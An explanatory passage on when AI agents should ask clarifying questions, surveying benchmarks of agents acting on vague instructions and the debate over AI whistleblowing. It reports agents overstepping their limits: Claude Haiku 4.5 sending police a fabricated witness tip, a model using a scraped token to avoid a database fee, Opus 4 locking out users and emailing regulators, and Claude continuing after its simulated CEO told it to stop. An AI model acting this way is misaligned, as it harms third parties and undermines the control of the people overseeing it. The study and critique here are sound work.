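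With these numbers, the agent can skip the question only if it is more than 60% sure of the folder when deletion can be undone, or more than 99.7% sure when it can't.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no value of this kind if the agent would do the same thing whatever the reply. For example, asking when the user made the backups is pointless if the agent would delete the same folder whatever the date.

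Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the formula into a procedure for language models. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, simulates the possible replies to each question and updates the probabilities for each reply. It asks the question with the highest net value, after subtracting a penalty for asking, and acts once no question has a positive net value. In one example, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, and the penalty per question was the same. The agent kept asking about the patient for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

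The researchers compared this procedure with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions, and chose the best setting for each rule in hindsight. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the procedure beat all of them when the penalty per question was 0.05 points or less. It lost by about 0.9 points when the penalty was 0.1 or 0.2. At 0.2, the best policy was to ask no questions, but the agent still asked. The formula depends on the model's probabilities, which were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

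### Vague instructions to coding agents

In July 2026, Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested how agents handle vague instructions for running software systems in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. The 69 tasks included deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. The researchers based each task on a real incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. They cite the 2026 PocketOS incident, in which an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the company's live database and its backups.

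They rewrote each instruction in three ways:

| What they varied | Levels | Safest version | Vaguest or most dangerous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 4 | States exactly what to do | Leaves out the context and hints at a live system |
| Target | 4 | Names one object | "The old one", which fits several objects |
| Possible damage | 2 | A contained system | A shared or live system where mistakes can't be undone |

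All the combinations made 32 versions of each task, for a total of 2,208 instructions. The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same throughout. The agents could run commands without approval, and a program compared the system before and after to find what they had changed.

Agents acted a little less often when the target was vaguer, in 59.5% of runs instead of 70.9%. When they did act, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs with a named target, but in only 8.6% with the vaguest target, where they changed the wrong object in 75.1%. Vague intent did less harm, because an agent that knew which object the user meant could often work out what to do.

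The possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. Agents asked questions steadily more often as the target got vaguer, but the possible damage hardly affected how often they asked. Claude Code running the model Haiku 4.5, the combination that asked most often, asked in 42.0% of the low-damage runs and 47.1% of the high-damage ones.

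According to the formula, this pattern is wrong. In the backup example, if a mistake wastes 600 minutes instead of 5, the certainty the agent needs to act without asking rises from 60% to 99.7%, so it should ask in many more cases. When the user has clearly named the target, the agent has no reason to ask about it, even if the action is dangerous. But three quarters of the instructions had an unclear target, so the average rate of asking should still have risen noticeably.

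The agents' behaviour is partly defensible, because the researchers changed only the wording. An agent that looked around may have found the same files in both versions and discounted the warning. But an agent that can't tell how much damage a command might do has a reason to find out before running it.

Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask when they can see that a specific fact is missing. An agent that finds four failed jobs can ask which one the user meant. A warning that mistakes will affect everyone doesn't identify a missing fact, so it gives the agent nothing specific to ask about.

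### The software around the model

A model controls a computer through a harness, the software that runs its commands and returns the results. Ji and colleagues tested two models in two harnesses each and a third model in one. The table gives percentages of all runs. "Overstepped" means the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed.

| Harness and model | Did only the right thing | Overstepped | Asked a question |
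|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 |

The paper's abstract reports that 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but those figures cover only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27–46%.

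Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode. The researchers suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user a question. They recommend harnesses that do this, but here the agent overstepped equally often in both harnesses, and runs in which it did only the right thing were less common in Codex. It seems to have asked mostly when it would otherwise have acted correctly or stopped without asking, rather than when it would have made a mistake. Nobody answered the questions, so we don't know how many of those runs would have ended well.

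These were mostly small models, and the leading agents of late 2026 may judge danger better. In a later study, newer models also had trouble noticing what an instruction leaves out.

### Missing goals and missing rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gave agents 48 tasks in seven versions each. One version was complete. In the others, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the rules (such as which files the agent may not open) were either ambiguous or missing. The study tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

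They checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it followed the rules. The last column shows an estimate of how often it would have done both if the user had answered its questions. All figures are percentages.

| Instruction | Finished | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
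| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Rules missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When the goal was missing, most agents failed to finish, and answers would have let them complete much of that work. When the context was missing, answers would have helped less, but again mainly by letting agents finish. When the rules were missing, agents finished as often as usual but nearly always broke one, and answers would have prevented very few of these violations.

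The reason is that agents hardly ever asked about rules. Nobody replied to the agents in the experiment, so the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete instruction. The estimated gain is therefore roughly

share of runs with a question × (success with complete instructions − success without an answer)

When the rules were missing, agents never succeeded without an answer, so a gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked in only about 4% of runs, compared with roughly a third when the goal was missing. An agent without a goal soon gets stuck, but an agent that doesn't know a file is forbidden can open it and keep working.

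In one scheduling task, the researchers deleted the line that banned access to private material but still marked agents down for breaking the ban. No agent could be sure that the ban existed, so the zero is partly a result of the test's design. However, the user's private files were still accessible, and a careful assistant would suspect that some of them were off limits. The estimates may also be too generous, because they assume that any question, however narrow, would have brought a complete answer.

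The harness again made a large difference. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three. NullClaw's success rate was 2.3 points lower than Codex's when the agents' questions went unanswered, but would have been 6.4 points higher with answers.

### Early and late questions

An answer can also come too late. For the backups, the question loses all its value once the agent has permanently deleted a folder. Most tasks lose value more gradually. An agent may spend 30 steps on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant the company's financial quarters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

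value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work that already depends on the missing fact)

The researchers expected a missing goal to affect nearly every step and a missing input, such as the name of a data file, to affect only some. To test this, they stopped agents from asking questions and supplied the missing fact at five points in the task. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts, for short tasks with software tools and for code repairs.

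| When the fact arrived | Tools, goal | Tools, input | Code, goal | Code, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the instruction | 80 | 57 | 83 | 83 |
| 10% of the way through | 78 | 46 | 86 | 100 |
| 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 | 92 |
| 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 | 79 |
| 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 | 79 |
| 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 | 75 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 | 63 |

The paper's abstract concludes that answers about the goal lose nearly all their value after 10% of the task, while answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway. The results on the tool tasks fit the claim about goals, since an early answer nearly doubled the success rate and one at 70% had no effect. Support for the claim about inputs is much weaker. Between 10% and 30% of the way through, both kinds of answer lost about three quarters of their benefit, which left answers about inputs three points ahead on 28 cases.

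The results on code repair tasks don't match the abstract's account. Even when it arrived 90% of the way through the task, an answer about the goal raised success from 46% to 71%. But some repairs needed only one step, so a "late" answer arrived at the same moment as an early one, which makes late answers look better than they are. On a third set of tasks, in a simulated company, agents succeeded too rarely to show much about the effect of timing. The evidence supports asking about the goal early, but it doesn't establish a precise deadline for other questions.

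The researchers also ran 300 sessions in the simulated company to see when models ask on their own. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An agent with the wrong goal may have done half of the wrong task by the time it asks. Chat models often make the opposite mistake of answering before they have all the requirements, but in both cases the model starts work on an assumption.

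### Several agents and one person

So far, each question has taken a fixed two minutes. When one person supervises several agents, a question can take more time in total, because it may delay the answer to another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model.

In their example, a manager has several agents, each handling a purchase. Each agent needs to know the latest acceptable delivery date, which may be in the records of earlier orders. In each period, an agent can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the date. It can also send the manager a question and continue searching or working while it waits. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

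Suppose an agent has nothing left to do except find the date, and its question is already waiting. While the manager is away, it should keep searching as long as

q × (η + w / a) > c

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the manager's answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the chance that the manager is available in any period and c is the cost of a search. If answers and delays each cost 1, the manager is there half the time and a search costs 0.1, then a search is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 3.3%. Each failed search makes it less likely that the date is in the records, so eventually the agent should just wait.

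In the model, an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can work while it waits for an answer. In one case, the manager has a 50% chance of having to answer, and a single unit of extra work raises it to 75%, even though every agent is behaving optimally. A low number of questions is therefore weak evidence that agents are using someone's time well.

Which question the manager should answer first also depends on all the waiting tasks. Suppose purchase A is urgent, but its date is probably in the records, while purchase B is less urgent and its date probably isn't. With only these two, the manager should answer A first. If a third purchase, C, arrives and its date can't be in the records, the manager should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its date without help, leaving the manager free to answer C.

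The researchers' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible. That was 18–31% lower than the average costs of three simple rules, which included always asking and searching once before asking. The advantage over always asking was small when the manager was always available and large when the manager was rarely there.

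They also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out invented purchases. When searches were expensive and the manager was available a quarter of the time, the method cost 11.2% less on average than a version that ignored the delays between tasks, though results varied widely across the ten cases. When searches were expensive but the manager was always available, the two cost the same.

The model leaves out guessing, since its agents never act without the missing fact. Every answer they receive is also correct. A company could use the model to decide how to divide a manager's attention, but not to decide whether an agent should, while the manager is away, delete the folder that is more likely to be the right one.

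### Training agents to ask

An answer helps only if the agent uses it. Dong and colleagues' formula assumes an agent that always takes the best action after each reply, but a small model may ignore the reply or misread it. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measures a question's value for the particular agent that will ask it.

During training, the researchers stop a task partway and continue it from the same point several times with the agent first asking a chosen question and receiving an answer, and several times with the agent carrying on as it normally would. The question's value is the difference in average results. A small second model, the controller, learns to predict this value, and the agent trains on the same results. The researchers repeat the measurements as training goes on, because a question's value rises as the agent gets better at using answers and falls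 as it gets better at working without them. In use, the controller chooses the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero.

With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning, it scored 63.7%, against 26.7% for the untrained model and 50.5% for the best rival method. It also correctly judged whether an instruction was incomplete 84.0% of the time, 6.5 points better than the best rival. In seven of the other settings, the gains were only 0.8 to 2.8 points, which could easily be chance with three training runs each.

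Most of the improvement in travel planning was in the agent itself, which still scored 59.5% without the controller. Keeping the controller's early predictions instead of updating them lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings tested.

Another comparison suggests that a question can be informative without being useful. Choosing training questions by how much the answers revealed about the user worked worse than the value-based method in all six settings, and worse than no guidance at all in two customer service settings.

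In one set of requests with missing information, CLEAT resolved every missing point only 34.9% of the time. All the users were simulated, and training it requires replaying the same conversation several times, which no real user would put up with.

### Too many questions

People may find an agent that keeps asking questions more trouble than it is worth. The best evidence on this comes from Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, because they tested a trained assistant with real people.

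They removed details from long descriptions of photographs, then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for recovering those details by questioning a simulated user. Training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% with the same number of questions allowed. When the model couldn't ask questions, training made almost no difference, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

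In the human test, 76 people tried to recreate pictures by describing them to an assistant, and could stop answering its questions whenever they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The pictures were also closer to the originals. But the questions were longer, and the total text in each exchange rose from about 195 words to 267. The participants also had the picture in front of them, so they always knew the answer, unlike someone planning a holiday, who may not know what they want yet.

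This suggests that people may need to answer fewer questions if the questions are better. A stronger objection concerns permission prompts, in which a coding agent shows a command and asks the user to approve it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", where people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. Some users turn the prompts off.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts. A test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.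 Anthropic has now made automated review the default on most of its plans. The company sells the product and ran the tests, so it has an interest in the result, but a fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from tired reviewers.

A prompt that people approve by habit has little value under the formula, because the reply hardly depends on whether the command is right. Suppose the agent is about to delete last year's backups permanently, and asks the user only to approve the command. If the user catches 5% of mistakes and always approves a correct command, the expected result is

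0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.95 × 600 − 2 = −108

This is barely better than the −112 from deleting without asking. Asking "Last year's backups or the retired server's?" takes the same two minutes and has an expected result of 8, because the user has to choose one to answer it.

People seem to engage when there is more to decide. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of those plans may just have been bad, but the rejections show that users don't approve everything by reflex. Automated review could save their attention for choices like these. A classifier may flag deleting backups as dangerous, but it can't determine which ones the user wanted to keep.

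## A false police tip and other actions taken on thin evidence

In most of those experiments, an agent could damage only a test system. On July 18, 2026, during an Anthropic test on the live internet, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement about a real unsolved murder. Its only information about the murder came from a web page, and nobody had asked it to contact the police.

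### The Philadelphia tip

Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In an automated test, Claude had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the main details from the company's report. The instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything "destructive", but they did not rule out submitting forms.

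One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips from the public. At 11:27 p.m., Claude filled in the form for one case. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named a street it had found on the page. The site gave no description of the killer. Claude also asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields empty.

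A spam filter caught the message, and it never reached investigators. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, the police didn't know about the message until Anthropic told them.

Anthropic hadn't known either. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing old test records in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving apparently safer ones like this until last. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude had sent it, and ended the test that day. The police say Anthropic told them on October 7. In its report, Anthropic gives the date as October 8, when the two sides met, and says it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. By the police's date, Anthropic had known for nine days that the department's tip records contained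 a false statement before it told anyone there. The department called the overall delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases in its report as minimal. That seems right for this case, because the spam filter stopped the tip. But a false sighting can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and nothing in Anthropic's test would have stopped a more convincing tip.

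### Where Claude should have stopped

Claude could have avoided the problem by choosing a different task. It was free to invent any example, and either looking up the department's phone number or counting the cases from a particular year would have fully met the instruction.

Once the AI had opened the form, it lacked the facts to fill it in. Asking the researchers wouldn't have helped, because they hadn't seen anyone near the scene either. The tenant whose lease failed to upload could send it again, but nobody in this test could supply the missing information, so the only honest option was to leave the form blank.

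Before pressing the button, Claude also needed to know whether it was allowed to submit real forms to a police department. Asking would have been useful, since any researcher could have answered with a yes or no. If nobody was available at 11:27 at night, Claude should have moved on to another page, because abandoning an example task does very little harm.

So Claude had neither the facts nor the authority it needed, and lacking either one was reason enough to stop. The table shows what Claude should have done with one or both.

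| | Not authorised to submit forms | Authorised to submit forms |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the murder | Leave the form alone (the real case) | Leave the form alone, because any sighting would be false |
| Has found real evidence | Tell the researchers, who can contact the police | Submit the evidence and explain that an AI system found it |

The instructions made the gap in authority easy to miss, because a list of forbidden actions can suggest that everything else is allowed, and "destructive" usually refers to deleting or damaging something. In *AM-BENCH*, agents hardly ever asked about rules that their instructions left out. Still, the researchers couldn't have listed every unacceptable action in advance, and few people would need a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case.

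Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. This doesn't fit the tip very well, because no restriction was blocking Claude. For the tip specifically, Anthropic says Claude appears to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone, but that further analysis may change this view.

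If that is right, Claude treated a live form as a practice exercise. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how it wants the model to behave, has a rule for this situation. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes it: "it's also prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". A model that isn't sure whether a police form is live should therefore assume that it is.

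### Other forms and a database fee

In a related test, the researchers told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times it submitted the form by mistake because it expected another page asking for confirmation. Claude's authority was clear, but it didn't know what the button would do. An agent in that position should assume that any button that might submit the form will submit it. Novaknown, drawing on reporting by the New York Times, also describes 20 visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through a US State Department form. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

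In another case, which "persistence" describes well, the model seems to have had all the facts it needed. Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project that required data from a state agency's paid database. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude took an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, from the agency's public dashboard and used it to query the database without paying. More information about the database wouldn't have made this acceptable. Claude needed the agency's permission or a researcher willing to pay, so it should have stopped and reported the fee.

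Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the report in testing, and it is changing Claude's training. Blocking known cases is weak evidence that the tools will catch new ones, which may look quite different. Cutting off the internet is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement, just as withholding a private fact works better than telling a model not to mention it. But this protects outsiders only from Anthropic's own tests. Customers use agents on the live web every day, and many of those agents would be useless without it.

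Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification. The timeline partly supports this, because the public learned of the tip only when Anthropic searched its own records and chose to publish.

### Claude Opus 4 and the evidence of fraud

The Philadelphia tip was based on no evidence, but a year earlier another Claude model took drastic action when it had a great deal of evidence.

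In May 2025, Anthropic published a safety report, called a system card, for its new model Claude Opus 4. In some tests, researchers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a command line, and an instruction such as "act boldly" or "take initiative". In response, the model frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. In one example, while working for an invented drug company, it emailed US regulators to report fraud in a clinical trial.

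The instruction to "act boldly" gave the AI some authority, but not much. It doesn't name a regulator or a newspaper, just as "delete the old backups" doesn't name a folder. An employer who wrote it might have wanted an assistant that fixes errors without waiting for approval.

The evidence was also weaker than it looked. Documents can be detailed and consistent but still wrong. The model couldn't interview anyone, check whether an important email was missing, or find out whether the company's lawyers were already investigating. A human employee with the same documents could at least ask colleagues. The system card warned that this kind of intervention could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

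More documents don't solve this problem if they all come from the same source. Someone who forges one incriminating email can forge ten, and the tenth adds very little evidence, though it may make the model more confident. In the tests, the company was fictional, so an email to a real regulator would have reported a crime that never happened.

The design of such tests may also encourage action. Anthropic's discussion of a related experiment with invented company emails, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, suggests that the setup may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's advice that a gun on stage in the first act should go off later. A model that finds damning evidence in a short file may assume that it is supposed to use it, which resembles the conversational explanation of the dilution effect. In a real mailbox, the same email would sit among thousands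 of others. The tests therefore show what the model could do when the setup encourages action, but not how often it would report anyone in normal use.

The system card advised caution with instructions that invite "high-agency behavior" in contexts that could look ethically questionable. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) later supported this advice, finding that agents reported wrongdoing much more often when told to act morally. They reported it less often when given more tools and a detailed workflow, perhaps because they had something else to do.

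### The case for reporting

Whether Opus 4 was right to report wrongdoing on its own is a separate question from whether any AI system should. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents sometimes have a duty to pass on evidence of severe wrongdoing by the organisations that make or deploy them. AI systems now process far more data than people can check. Companies also know much more about their products than users do, and an agent inside one could reduce that imbalance.

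Their main example is the software that asks website visitors to consent to data collection. Earlier studies found that some sites collected data even when visitors hadn't consented. A reporting system inside this software could detect the problem and alert the company, then report it to an auditor if nothing changed. The proposal is modest because the software would check its own records against one well-defined rule, without judging anyone's character or motives.

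A company that replaces its accounting staff with AI agents loses the people who might have noticed and reported fraud. If the agents never report anything, fraud becomes easier to commit. An agent that reports fraud also doesn't risk losing a salary, as a human whistleblower might.

Slavkovik and colleagues also argue that agents shouldn't obstruct people who want to blow the whistle. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a related experiment, in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm, and kept doing so after a simulated Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told it to stop. It also helped an employee blow the whistle. Helping an employee avoids much of the objection to an AI acting alone, because the employee can check the facts and take responsibility for the decision. But Claude also overruled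 the person in charge, and it would have been just as persistent if the safety test had been faulty and the chief executive had been right. The researchers built the scenario to create this conflict, so it's another poor guide to ordinary behaviour.

### The case against reporting

The strongest practical objection is that serious wrongdoing is rare, so even an accurate system would accuse many innocent people. Suppose a model reads a million conversations, and 1 in 10,000 reveals a serious crime. The model flags 95% of those conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

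| | Conversations | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crime | 100 | 95 |
| No serious crime | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of its reports would be correct. For even half of them to be correct, the model's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Police and regulators would soon ignore the reports, including the 95 correct ones.

O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models* predicts that many of the victims will be people who are "just plain curious", such as someone who asks how a nuclear weapon works. It also stresses that nobody has solved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. If a model can decide to contact the police, an attacker could use it to send them false accusations just by putting the right document in the victim's mailbox.

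Accurate reports also do harm. If assistants reported their users, some people with serious problems would stop asking for help, like patients who don't trust a doctor to keep their records private. Doctors and lawyers may still break confidentiality in a few cases of serious danger.

Much of the disagreement is about who should receive the report. An email to a journalist can ruin someone before anyone has checked the accusation. A note to the company's compliance department can be wrong without doing much damage, but it may go to the people responsible for the fraud. It is hard to design a single channel that avoids both problems.

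### Authorised channels

Slavkovik and colleagues try to solve this with a series of channels. Level 0 is the company's internal compliance department, level 1 is an independent auditor and level 2 is a regulator. An agent must start at level 0 unless the case is urgent. Writing ℓ for the level of the channel the agent uses, their rule is

correct procedure = (ℓ = 0) or (urgent and ℓ = 1 or 2)

A report counts as protected whistleblowing only if it follows this procedure and meets several other conditions:

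- It breaks a duty of secrecy and goes through an authorised channel.
- It accuses the organisation that made or deployed the agent, which the researchers call the producer.
- The agent had privileged access to the information, and claims that it shows non-trivial wrongdoing.
- The claim is coherent, and no highly reliable evidence contradicts it.

If a report qualifies, the institution replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym, limits who can see the information and opens an investigation. If it doesn't, the institution treats it as an unauthorised disclosure and can impose a penalty.

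Under these rules, Opus 4's email to the regulators would qualify only if the fraud was urgent and the regulators had an authorised channel. An email to a newspaper would never qualify. The Philadelphia tip would fail almost every test, because it accused no producer, revealed no secret and reported someone "matching the description" on a site that had no description.

The condition about evidence is the weakest part of the proposal. A claim passes if nothing reliable contradicts it, which is much easier than showing that it's true. A well-forged set of emails would pass, for the same reason that the lease with an altered notice period passes a check for sufficient context. The proposal leaves verification to the investigation that follows, but doesn't explain how that investigation would work. It's also unclear what happens when the compliance department ignores a report that isn't urgent.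 The text allows the case to move up a level, but the formula would count a new report from the agent to an auditor as unauthorised, so presumably the institution has to pass the case on itself.

Companies have little reason to build any of this. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that it would cost money and expose embarrassing facts, and that attackers could use the channels to extract confidential information. They think regulators need to decide what machines may report and whether the developers of reporting systems get the legal protection that human whistleblowers have. They call their design a sketch, and nobody has tested it.

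The design deliberately leaves out reports about users. In one example from earlier work, a smart speaker records people planning a terrorist attack. In another, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's bedroom and calls the police. Most people would probably want a report in the first case and not in the second, but it's hard to write a rule that separates them and still works when the speaker has mistaken a film for a real conversation. Slavkovik and colleagues favour very strong privacy at home. They treat any exception as a question of when to break confidentiality, as a doctor might, rather than as whistleblowing.

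### The developers' rules

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution rules out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. It says that Claude could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after exhausting its other options, but that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may use a reporting channel if someone with the authority to do so has set one up for that purpose. Otherwise it should raise its concerns with the people it's working for, or decline to continue. The constitution says that this may fall short of what an exemplary human professional would do.

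One reason for the rule is that Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or learn the wider circumstances, and people may deliberately deceive it. Another is that all copies of a model are identical, so an error of judgement can repeat across thousands of conversations. A model that wrongly suspects fraud at one company could make a false report about every company with similar files, whereas a human employee who made the same mistake would make only one.

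According to the constitution, an agent's pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. It suggests reducing the delay by, for example, continuing with other work while waiting or making choices that are easy to reverse. If Claude can't complete a task as specified, it can report that. It also shouldn't take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. The "would prohibit if asked" condition covers the Philadelphia case, where the researchers' instructions hadn't banned forms but the researchers would obviously have refused permission to send a false sighting to the police.

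OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Versions from 2025 tell agents to work within an agreed scope, which can cover acceptable side effects and when to pause for approval. They also tell models not to take on the extra goal of enforcing laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries and under human oversight. It treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what they want, but says more capable models should use judgement where the instructions don't cover the situation.

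The two companies are therefore asking a model to use its judgement to fill gaps in its instructions but distrust that judgement when the stakes are high, which is quite difficult. In Philadelphia, both principles would have led Claude to leave the form alone. They conflict in the fraud case, where a model might sincerely conclude that its employer's real intentions, or the public's interests, require an urgent email to a regulator. Anthropic flatly prohibits the email, which will sometimes let a real fraud continue.

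Written rules also have to affect what models do. Haiku 4.5's tip is not a fair test of the January constitution, because Anthropic had already released the model in October 2025. Mythos 5 is newer, but it still used the agency's token to avoid the fee.
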